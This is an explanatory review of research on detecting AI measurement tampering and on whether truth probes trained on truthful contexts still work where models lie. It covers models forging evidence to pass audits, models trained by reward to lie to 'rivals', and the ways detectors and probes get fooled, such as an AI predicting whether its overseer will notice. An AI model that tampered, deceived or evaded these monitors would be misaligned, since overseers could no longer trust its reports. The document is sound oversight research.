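The evidence-of-tampering probe was the best detector overall. It has an AUROC of 0.93 on the vault, compared with 0.91 for the dirtiness probe, in an appendix that compares the two on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tested a new method on the vault and the stories and reran the older detectors for comparison. They report the evidence-of-tampering probe's original scores as 0.95 on the vault and 0.86 on the stories, and they obtained 0.985 and 0.961 when they reran it.

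| Dataset | Best detector without true labels | AUROC in 2023 | AUROC in 2025 | Ground-truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Evidence of tampering | 0.95 | 0.985 | Higher |
| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering | 0.86 | 0.961 | Almost perfect |
| Text properties | Evidence of tampering | Above chance | – | Much higher |
| Function correctness | A simple fine-tuning baseline | Low | – | Much higher, but still low |

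The ground-truth results in the last column are from 2023.

Roger and colleagues still describe the vault result in two incompatible ways in the latest version of their paper. In the results section, they write that none of the four techniques that beat the baselines comes close to the ground-truth probe. In the summary table, they list the same four as coming close to matching it, and in the discussion they write that the best techniques almost match it on both the vault and the stories. The ground-truth probe can score at most 1, so a probe that scores 0.95 is within 0.05 of it, though it still puts one pair in twenty in the wrong order. The gap in the 2025 run is at most 0.015, which is clearly close.

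On the stories, the best detector in 2023 scored 0.86, which means it ranked about one pair in seven in the wrong order. The ground-truth probe was nearly perfect, so the claim of a near match was too strong. The 2025 score of 0.961 is much closer to the probe's.

Daniels and colleagues think the higher scores probably come from chance differences in the measurement predictor, such as its random starting weights and the order of its training data, though they don't rule out something more substantial. They caution against comparing their numbers directly with the earlier ones. They also used a smaller model for the stories, with 1 billion parameters instead of 1.4 billion. If chance can move a detector's score by 0.10, small differences between techniques in a single run mean little. The re-run also used models of the same generation as the original, so it doesn't show how the detectors behave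 on stronger ones.

On the stories, detectors fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, ranking the fakes above the genuine successes. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature separating real from fake positives runs against the natural generalization from the trusted stories. The detectors may have learned to recognise plans that are sure to impress the auditor. An AI that forges the website, the phone call and the records may be more likely to pass the audit than one that tries to earn a billion dollars from patents. A developer with labelled fakes could notice the problem and reverse the score. Without them, the developer could not tell from the trusted set that the score was backwards, and discarding the lowest-scoring examples would leave a larger share of fakes than before.

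The text properties gave weaker results. The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat both chance and the baselines, but both scored well below the ground-truth probe. On the function dataset, all the specialised methods did worse than the simple baselines, and even the ground-truth probe scored poorly compared with its scores on the other datasets.

One likely reason is that mixed test results are poor evidence of tampering. About 46,000 functions in the training data pass some tests and fail others because they contain ordinary bugs, and the evidence-of-tampering probe treats all of them as examples of tampering. The text properties have a milder form of this problem, since GPT-4 may find a hint of joy or a prediction in a passage that has none of the intended changes.

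The measurements in these two datasets are also harder to predict, with predictor AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, compared with at least 0.91 on the vault and the stories. A model that can't predict which tests a function will pass may not be computing whether the function is correct. The results can't show which difficulty did more harm, because there are only four datasets and both difficulties occur in the same two.

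Results from the vault may not carry over to real programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and the common words in the templates, with random letters, the predictor was almost as accurate as before and the detectors' scores were similar. They take this as a hint that the models mostly pick up patterns in the data that have little to do with understanding code. Such patterns could come from the templates and be absent from real programs. Smaller models without much training on code did worse on average, and their scores varied widely depending on which hard templates were missing. In a separate check on the main model, scores on programs built from held-out action templates were similar to scores on the rest.

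### What the trusted set contributed

The evidence-of-tampering probe ignores the trusted outcome labels and treats every trusted program as an example without tampering, whether the diamond is safe or stolen. The dirtiness probe uses only the trusted programs whose measurements look good, and it uses no other information about the outcome. Both probes rely on the trusted set for assurance that nobody interfered with its episodes. The information that distinguishes tampering comes from outside the trusted set, either from measurements that contradict each other or from good-looking examples that may be fake.

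Roger and colleagues tried two variations, which show that the detector depends heavily on which examples are used as cases without contradictions. Adding untrusted examples whose measurements are all bad to these cases worked about as well as the standard version on the vault but not on the stories. Adding untrusted examples whose measurements look good didn't work, because it labels the fakes among them as free of tampering.

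Among the detectors that do rely on the trusted labels, trusted fine-tuning and the trusted probe did poorly on the vault and ranked the stories backwards, while PACE, which also fits its probe to the trusted labels, did much better on both. PACE differs from the trusted probe only in removing a direction, which it finds using the measurements on untrusted examples. So the labels became useful once the untrusted measurements had ruled out one wrong interpretation of them.

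The 2025 method, ACE, uses the trusted labels and the untrusted inputs, but no measurements from the untrusted set. It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted set but disagree confidently on some of the untrusted examples. On the vault, Daniels and colleagues found that its AUROC was within 0.01 of the evidence-of-tampering probe's. On the stories, it was clearly below that probe's but far above the simple baselines'. A detector can therefore make use of the untrusted set without relying on contradictory measurements, which could help against an AI whose failed attempts at tampering leave no trace.

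Daniels and colleagues also gave ACE two other kinds of help. They set it to expect its two classifiers to disagree on at least a tenth of the untrusted examples, and about a tenth of those examples were fakes. They also specified the direction of the disagreement, since tampering in these datasets makes a failure look like a success and never the reverse. The direction determines which classifier to keep. A developer might reasonably assume the direction but would have to estimate the share of fakes.

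### When the evidence is in the text

Roger and colleagues tried to break their best technique and succeeded with a variant of the stories. They added a section to each story that reveals whether the auditor's findings will be inconsistent and whether the auditor will come across evidence of tampering. This made the evidence very easy to predict, and the evidence-of-tampering probe stopped working.

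The added section creates a new correlation between tampering and the auditor finding evidence, similar to the one between the outcome and the measurements. The probe trains on trusted stories, where nobody tampers and the auditor finds no evidence, and on stories with contradictory measurements, where somebody tampers and the auditor finds evidence. The two differ only in fake positives, where the tampering succeeds and the auditor finds nothing. A probe that learned to predict what the auditor finds gives these stories the same clean score as trusted ones.

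Stories don't normally include their own audit results, and Roger and colleagues note that the variant may be impossible to solve even if detecting realistic tampering is possible. But the same problem could arise without any added text. An AI trying to tamper successfully has a reason to predict whether the overseer would notice, and its activations may then represent that prediction more clearly than the tampering itself.

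Part of the trouble seems to come from the measurement predictor. When the researchers trained a whole model from scratch to separate the trusted stories from the contradictory ones, some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on the same variant. Retraining the whole predictor for that task gave no such improvement over the probe. The researchers suspect that learning to predict untrusted measurements makes a model attend to whether evidence will turn up, and that this persists through later training. This complicates the general strategy, which relies on the predictor to supply the knowledge that the detector reads out. Fine-tuning the whole model had also made the technique worse on the ordinary vault and text properties datasets, so a developer can't switch to whole-model training everywhere.

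*Weak-to-strong generalization* is the broader problem of training a capable model with labels from a less capable supervisor. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post by the benchmark's creators, argues that tampering should be easier to handle than the general problem because it has more structure, such as the evidence that failed attempts may leave behind. The post acknowledges that it lacks a precise definition of measurement tampering that would settle whether a dataset has this structure. The lack of a definition matters for the function dataset, where the probe's assumption failed and a developer with only the trusted labels and the measurements would have had no low score to reveal the failure.

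### Fixed data

The people who built the four datasets decided how the tampering would work. They wrote the vault's actions by hand, and no AI in any of the datasets gained anything by tampering. Roger and colleagues tuned the training settings without the true labels on untrusted data, but they used those labels to decide which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, and an overseer wouldn't have those labels.

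No policy (a system that chooses actions) was trained against any of the detectors. In practice, a developer would want to do this by lowering the reward for suspicious episodes. One commenter on the follow-up post argued that such training teaches an AI both to avoid tampering and to hide it, and that a smart enough AI will end up hiding it. A reply expressed the hope that the reasons for a good result look clearly different inside the model when it tampers, and that a detector reading those internals would keep working as the model improves. Because the datasets were fixed, the results can't show which view is right.

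Training a policy would also change the data that the best detector depends on. An AI that loses reward whenever its measurements contradict each other will produce fewer contradictions. Roger and colleagues expect that the data might then include many real successes and many complete fakes, but very little partial tampering for the evidence-of-tampering probe to learn from. To replace the missing examples, they propose that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or developers could train a copy of the system with a weaker penalty for contradictions and let it tamper in a safer environment. Either way, the probe would learn from tampering by people or a copy, and developers would have to rely on it to recognise tampering by the system they actually use.

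## Does a probe trained where the model is truthful work where it is not?

The models in the tampering benchmark predicted measurements and never had to answer a question falsely. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice but use a faulty rule that produces false answers for Bob. Experimenters can use them to test whether a probe fitted to truthful answers still picks out the truth when the model's answers are false.

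### Twelve ways of being wrong

Each of the twelve datasets consists of questions with two possible answers. Bob's rules are meant to resemble mistakes a person might make, so he is sometimes right by accident.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's most populous city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? |
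| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Science | Is this the right answer to the question? | Does the answer appear in the passage supplied? |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a negation? |
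| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the author's first name right? |
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | Is this result correct? | Is it the true result with the first digit raised by one? |

The arithmetic datasets cover addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, and addition modulo 113. Every dataset also has a measure of difficulty. Arithmetic examples are harder when the numbers are larger, city examples when the city is smaller, and book examples when the book has fewer reader ratings. Science, sentiment and inference questions are rated by how badly a family of existing language models did on them. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

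Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models. The largest had 12 billion parameters, which was modest even in 2023. For the main experiments, they trained only a small set of added weights, to disturb the models' existing knowledge as little as possible.

### The probes and the tests

They compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three of them read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The first, logistic regression, chooses the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The difference-in-means probe uses the average activations for true examples minus the average for false ones as its weights. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference but also adjusts for how the activations vary within each group.

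The other four probes use contrast pairs. The experimenters append "True" to one copy of the prompt and "False" to another, and the probe takes the activations at the appended word in both copies as input. Two of these probes again use logistic regression and difference-in-means. The other two fit their direction without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about one, and a related method, CRC, uses the direction along which the two copies differ most. Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true", so the experimenters set the sign with labelled Alice examples.

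In the simplest transfer test, they fitted a probe to Alice prompts of every difficulty and applied it to Bob prompts. Another test went from easy to hard Alice prompts, changing only the difficulty. The test closest to ELK changed both difficulty and character, going from easy Alice prompts to hard Bob prompts. An overseer who could verify only simple, truthful answers would be in this position. All the scores below come from the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

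### How much the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues report most results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

recovered share = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three AUROCs measure agreement with the truth. The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe fitted to correct answers on Alice prompts, both at the final layer. A probe scores 0 if it tracks the truth on Bob prompts no better than the floor probe does, and 1 if it tracks the truth there as well as the ceiling probe does on Alice prompts.

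The best method on average was logistic regression on contrast pairs. When they fitted it to easy Alice prompts and tested it on hard Bob prompts, its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

The paper gives 75%, and the small difference comes from rounding. The same method recovered 89% when it was trained on Alice prompts of every difficulty and tested on Bob prompts of every difficulty. An overseer couldn't have known in advance that this method would do best, but the choice among the supervised probes wasn't critical, since all five recovered between 60% and 75% in the harder test. The share recovered was higher for more capable models.

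The averages combine very different results across datasets. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% on the hemisphere and sentiment questions, 49% on subtraction (an AUROC of about 0.63, with a ceiling of 0.90), and 40% on the science questions.

The recovered share can also mislead, because it depends on the size of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. For modular addition, the probe recovered 73% of the gap, but the ceiling was only 0.60, so its AUROC was about 0.57. For capitals, it recovered −103%, yet its AUROC was about 0.85. The models had barely learned Bob's mistakes there, so the floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) were close together, and a score slightly below the floor produced a large negative percentage. For authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, so the percentage is meaningless.

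*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the tests on two models of about 3 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. Difference-in-means probes fitted to easy Alice prompts averaged 0.75 and 0.78 on hard Bob prompts. But on squaring, no probe fitted to easy Alice prompts scored above 0.54 in either model, although the models' own answers to hard Alice prompts scored 0.76 and 0.77. Both models therefore contained information that distinguished right squares from wrong ones when the prompt named Alice, but the probes didn't find it when the prompt named Bob. On capitals, the models' own answers to hard Bob prompts were more accurate than any of the probes, and a probe has little to offer where the model is already truthful.

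In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, the two methods that fit without labels, and use them only to choose the sign of the direction they find, unexpectedly did better when restricted to easy, truthful prompts. CCS recovered 54% when fitted to easy Alice prompts and 15% when fitted to everything, including hard prompts and ones that name Bob. CRC fell from 54% to 36%. The wider fits did worse even though the experimenters chose their signs with correct labels, which no overseer would have. In the wider data, the direction these methods look for may be something other than truth.

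Prompt wording also affected the results. When the experimenters replaced the single prompt format with ten or more varied ones for Mistral 7B, the average share across methods fell from 63% to 41%. CCS fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, the average rose to 61%.

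### Why middle layers did better than late ones

Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth on Bob prompts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. A likely reason is that the last layers have to produce the next word, so a probe fitted there to Alice prompts can succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give. The earliest layers carry little information about either the truth or the model's output.

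The late-layer probes that failed had learned to track something other than the truth, which was still present in those layers. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to correct labels on Bob prompts, it scored 0.862 at the final layer, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice prompts.

Probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob prompts didn't switch to the model's output either when applied to Alice prompts. The middle layers therefore seem to represent both characters' answers, whichever one the prompt names, and the training labels determine which one a probe reads. Mallen and colleagues doubt that this extends to ordinary models, which can imitate far more characters than their activations can represent at once.

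Later work on other tasks also found differences between layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the direction that separates true from false in a model's activations with and without a background text in the prompt. In the early layers of all four models, the two directions were almost at right angles, and in the middle layers they were much closer together. In some cases they separated again in later layers, mostly when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. Adding a text would therefore rotate the direction less for a middle-layer probe. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that signals of lying were weak in roughly the first ten layers and strongest from about layer 15 to layer 30, even though the final answer was dishonest throughout.

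But the best depth may depend on the subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth of factual statements becomes separable from confounding features, such as negation, only in the middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic statements keeps emerging through the late layers. A rule that favours the earliest useful layer might therefore choose too early a layer for arithmetic. That could have hurt the probes on subtraction, though the same rule worked well for addition and multiplication, where the best method recovered 81% and 88%.

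### A secret for allies and a lie for rivals

Jayabahu reported a much worse failure in September 2026, using a simple game. The system prompt tells the model the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and each prompt supplies a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

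In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival, and it lost points for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. After training, it lied on every evaluation trial with a rival.

The ally trials are the trusted set, and they have perfect aliasing: the true bit is always the answer that the game prescribes, so a single probe fits both labels. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which means the probe's two AUROCs must add up to one:

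AUROC for truth = chance that a trial with bit 1 outscores a trial with bit 0

AUROC for the prescribed answer = chance that a trial with bit 0 outscores a trial with bit 1 = 1 − AUROC for truth

Suppose the probe gives two rival trials with bit 1 the scores 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 the scores 0.5 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer is 1 on the bit-0 trials, which score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. The two AUROCs sum to 1 by arithmetic, so this would hold for any model, even with ties.

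At Gemma's final layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. It ranked almost every pair of trials backwards, so it would score 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe to ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. The 0.006 therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

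The new probe's direction was partly aligned with the old one's but far from identical. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. If the new probe had reversed the old one, the cosine would have been −1.

### Two probes that both passed

The same ambiguity can make a single model seem to change with its instructions. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using fifteen different wordings and no training, so the weights stayed the same. He fitted a probe under one wording and froze it. For each of the other fourteen wordings, he compared the frozen probe with one refitted to the ally trials under that wording.

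The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe scored at least 0.875 on every wording. Two wordings made the model lie at nearly identical rates, about 80%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. On the wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so further tests on ally trials of that kind would not have given a reason to prefer the frozen one.

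A frozen probe can perform worse than a refitted one. Jayabahu froze probes fitted to both kinds of trial, then tested them on a version of the game where the model has to work out the bit. On one Gemma model, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted for the new version reached 1.000. Either result can mislead, because the activations may have changed since the frozen probe was fitted, and refitting changes the probe itself. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before treating a difference between scores as a change in the model.

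### How far the reversal extends

The reversal appeared in several models, but not in all of them. Jayabahu's results at the final layer include these:

| Model | How it came to deceive | Lies to rivals | Probe fitted to ally trials | Probe fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
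| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, with smaller training steps | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the bit was, which is why they appear to lie about half the time. Their answers to rivals carried no information about the truth, but their ally-fitted probes still ranked most rival trials correctly. Among the models that were truthful to allies at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, every ally-fitted probe scored below chance at the final layer. This pattern comes from one set of experiments. A probe can also reverse when the lying is less consistent, as it did in the instructed Gemma model, and Jayabahu found no simple behavioural measure that predicted the score across models.

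The perfect scores in the last column may partly reflect a larger training set. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal size. The larger set also included labelled rival trials, and a developer whose model has never been caught lying may have none. The mixed fit therefore shows that a probe can find the truth, but that developer may be unable to train one this way.

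The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. A probe could score 1.000 by reading a copy of the prompt that persists in the activations, rather than a conclusion that only the model has reached. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that require the model to infer the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the model has to compare the numbers to find that the bit is 0. In Gemma, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial could read a stated bit by layer 4. For the inferred bit, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it was probably not just reading a copied word. A probe fitted to two of the four prompt templates and then frozen scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

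This Gemma model was instructed to deceive, and it followed the instruction unreliably. It lied to rivals on about 55% of trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73%. Three attempts failed to train models, through reward, to deceive about a bit they had inferred. The evidence therefore lacks the case that matters most for ELK, a model that works something out for itself and then reliably lies about it.

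Even a probe that reads the bit accurately may be reading something the model doesn't use. Jayabahu added each probe's direction, at a range of strengths, to the activations at layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the bit was 1. With the ally-fitted direction, that share ranged from 16% to 93%. With the direction fitted to both kinds of trial, which read the truth far better, it ranged only from 37% to 52%.

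### Comparing the two studies

| | Quirky models | Ally and rival game |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning on Bob's wrong answers | Reward for lying, or only an instruction to lie |
| Task | Judge whether a proposed answer is correct | Report a bit, usually one the prompt states |
| False answers | Follow another rule, which sometimes gives the truth | Are always the opposite of the truth |
| Layer of the main result | The earliest informative one | The final one |
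| Probe fitted to truthful contexts | Recovered 89% of the gap | Had an AUROC of 0.006 |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of layer. In the main Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe worked through layer 16 of 42 and had begun to fail by the mid-twenties. In Jayabahu's main comparison, every model whose probe reversed had an earlier layer at which the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly. Mallen and colleagues had already seen late-layer probes follow the output. The two papers would look much more alike if Mallen and colleagues had reported only the final layer, or if Jayabahu had reported only the middle ones.

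The scores are also hard to compare because the tasks differ. A lie about a bit is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that follows the lie scores close to 0. On some datasets, Bob's faulty rules agree with the truth often enough that a probe could follow them and still score well above chance. A stated bit is also easier to decode than the answer to a hard subtraction, so Jayabahu's score of 1.000 doesn't mean that better probes would have recovered all the latent knowledge in the quirky models.

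Training seems to explain less. In an early comparison on Llama, the probe fitted on allies reversed in the reward-trained model but not in the instructed one, which could suggest that learned deception works differently inside the model than deception on request. But when Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models that behaved identically, perfectly truthful to allies and perfectly deceptive to rivals, the probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair. None of these models was fine-tuned on wrong answers, as the quirky models were, and further training can damage a probe in other ways.

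Together, the studies show that the truth often remains linearly decodable in contexts where a model's answers are false, sometimes up to the final layer. But a probe fitted to truthful contexts may not track it, and an overseer can't tell from a perfect score in truthful contexts whether it does. In both studies, the researchers found out by checking the probe against correct labels from the untruthful contexts.

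A probe is more likely to transfer if it is trained on a middle layer, but the useful range can be narrow. In the reward-trained Llama model in the second row of the results, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly only at layers 10 to 13 of 32. In a separate set of Llama runs, on a version of the game without letter codes, the layer with the best accuracy on ally trials fell between 11 and 14. A developer might therefore have found roughly the right layer using trusted data, but would have needed labelled rival trials to confirm it.

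### When the model simply makes a mistake

Both studies used models that switch between true and false answers when a word in the prompt changes. Mallen and colleagues point out that a more worrying model might never switch. It could always answer by a method that doesn't track the truth, as the human simulator does. Its answers to easy questions would be accurate, but truthful computation wouldn't have produced them, so a probe fitted to them might have no truthful context to learn from.

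In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for a similar ambiguity in four ordinary instruction-following models of up to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained to deceive. Lu had each model answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times, kept one right and one wrong answer per question, and asked the model whether each was correct. The model's judgement usually agrees with the facts, so the informative cases are right answers that it confidently rejects and wrong answers that it confidently endorses.

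A probe that tracks correctness should score correct answers the model rejects higher than wrong answers it endorses. Lu fitted difference-in-means probes to correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the wrong but endorsed answers higher, with AUROCs for this reversed ranking between 0.567 and 0.874. Correctness and self-judgement diverged in the middle and late layers, so a middle layer wasn't a safe choice here.

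Unlike in the ally trials, where correctness and the model's judgement always matched, the fitting data in this experiment included answers on which they disagreed. Every label was right, yet the probes still followed the judgement. A few such answers may not be enough when the probe's direction comes from a simple average over cases that mostly agree. Lu selected questions on which the models' answers varied and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how often this would mislead a monitor in ordinary use. They also don't rule out that a more flexible probe, or one adapted to the subject, would do better.

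Whether these probes failed at ELK depends on what they are meant to detect. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the system itself treats as most probable. By that definition, a probe that classifies a model's sincere mistake as true may be working correctly. It would be bad at checking facts but could still be good at detecting lies. But Lu measured self-judgement by asking the model, and a model with a reason to mislead could also answer that question falsely. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* gives a reason not to expect one direction to serve every purpose, since it finds that some directions in a model's activations track truth across many subjects while others work only in particular ones. It also cautions that a new type of deception may evade even a probe trained on many types.

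## How far do reliable labels on easy questions carry to hard ones?

In the experiments with quirky models, the best probe fitted to easy, truthful prompts recovered about three-quarters of the gap on hard prompts with false answers. Most research on easy-to-hard generalization leaves out the false answers and changes only the difficulty. Developers train a model on questions people can answer reliably, then rely on it for questions people can't.

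Reliable labels on easy questions could carry to hard ones if the model already knows more than the labels cover. A language model learns to predict text, and people write many things that are wrong, so its first answer to a physics question may be what a typical writer would say. A few correctly labelled easy questions might be enough to teach it that its developers want the truth. The model would already know the physics, so the difficulty of the labelled questions would hardly matter.

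### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Suppose two models each score 25%, which is chance, on four-option college physics questions. The first can solve many of them but doesn't yet treat the task as choosing the correct option. The second can't solve any. Ten easy examples might raise the first model's score to 60% and leave the second near 25%. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses "elicitation" for the first model's improvement and "teaching" for the kind the second would need. Because both models can start with the same score and improve with more data, neither fact shows which is happening. The amount of training needed is a better clue, since eliciting a latent ability may take very little.

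ELK concerns getting a model to report what it already knows. If a model has never learned college physics, third-grade labels don't contain that knowledge, and an overseer can't infer from the model's failure on college questions whether it would report what it does know.

### The results from 2024

Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard labels on four sets of questions, mainly with Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023. They usually put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. They also tried linear probes and light fine-tuning, each with 160 examples. Their recovered share works like the one for the quirky models, but it uses accuracy on hard questions instead of AUROC:

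recovered share = (accuracy with easy labels − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard labels − accuracy with none)

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| School science, by expert rating | Lowest of three | Highest of three | 98% ± 36 |
| School science, by thinking skill | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 100% ± 20 |
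| Science and mathematics | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| General knowledge | Combine 1–2 facts | Combine 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The headline share of 70% to 100% comes from the central estimates. The 95% intervals are much wider outside school science, and the college and general-knowledge results have p-values of about 0.08, which miss the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is strongest for a fairly modest step, from science for eight-year-olds to science for thirteen-year-olds.

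Easier examples helped less. On college questions, prompts with eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with third-grade questions recovered 57%. Still, ten third-grade questions could hardly have taught the model college science, which supports the view that the examples elicited knowledge it already had. To check whether the examples only showed the model how to lay out an answer, Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple questions in the same layout, and accuracy still depended on which questions the prompt contained. They couldn't rule out that Llama had seen the test questions and their answers before.

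Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They treated the first three levels as easy and trained Llemma, an open mathematics model, on solutions to those. On a test with problems from all levels, the 34-billion-parameter version scored 32.2%, against 35.4% after training on every level. Because that test includes easy problems, the similar scores are weak evidence about performance on hard ones. On levels 4 and 5 alone, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 14.9% after training on the easy levels and 13.7% after training on all five, so easy labels did as well as the full set there, though both scores were low.

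Sun and colleagues expected more from evaluators, models that score other models' solutions, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They trained evaluators on easy problems only, then sampled many solutions to each test problem and took a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. This beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on the harder problems. In programming, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 attempts raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems.

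An evaluator trained on easy problems can also supply rewards on hard problems whose answers nobody has. With these rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on the whole test, above the previous best of 33.0% for a comparable model trained on all levels. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a recovered share because models trained on easy problems sometimes outperformed those trained on all levels.

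### Ten levels of difficulty

Both of these papers divided questions into two or three groups, mostly by human judgment. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used ten groups, based on how well other language models answered the questions. It used published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six sets of questions, covering school science, arithmetic, competition mathematics, professional knowledge, logic puzzles and long stories such as murder mysteries.

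They then applied item response theory, which examiners use to rate questions and students together. In its simplest version, model *j* has an ability θⱼ, question *i* has a difficulty βᵢ, and

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the results. Kordi and colleagues got nearly the same difficulty ranking using only a quarter of the models (its correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.998). Two newer models that weren't used to make the ranking also did worse as difficulty rose.

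Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time, and measured how much this changed its accuracy on the other nine. They used seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The improvements shrank with distance from the training bin. On professional knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins but did much worse from about the middle of the range upwards. Across the six sets, accuracy on distant bins sometimes fell below its level before this training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either, and on the logic puzzles it reduced accuracy on the easy ones. Arithmetic and school science were exceptions. In arithmetic, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't. In school science, almost no training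 bin changed accuracy.

The drop below the starting point is the most worrying result for an overseer, because someone who fine-tunes a model on easy labels and has no hard ones would see the easy score rise and not know that the hard score had fallen.

The experiment doesn't directly contradict the 2024 results, because it measures something else. Kordi and colleagues report the change from the untrained model but leave out the score on the training bin, so the recovered share can't be calculated. A small change could therefore mean either that easy labels transferred badly or that hard labels wouldn't have helped. All seven models had also already been trained to answer questions through instruction tuning, so there may have been little left to elicit. That would explain the flat result in school science.

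The amount of training differed too. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 examples, making about 12 updates to a small set of added weights. With the settings Kordi and colleagues describe, a bin of 1,200 professional-knowledge questions produces about 750 updates to every weight in the model. Light training is more likely than heavy training to bring out what a model already knows without overwriting it. Nobody has varied the two separately on the same bins, so this explanation is untested.

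### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the two groups of researchers meant different things by "hard".

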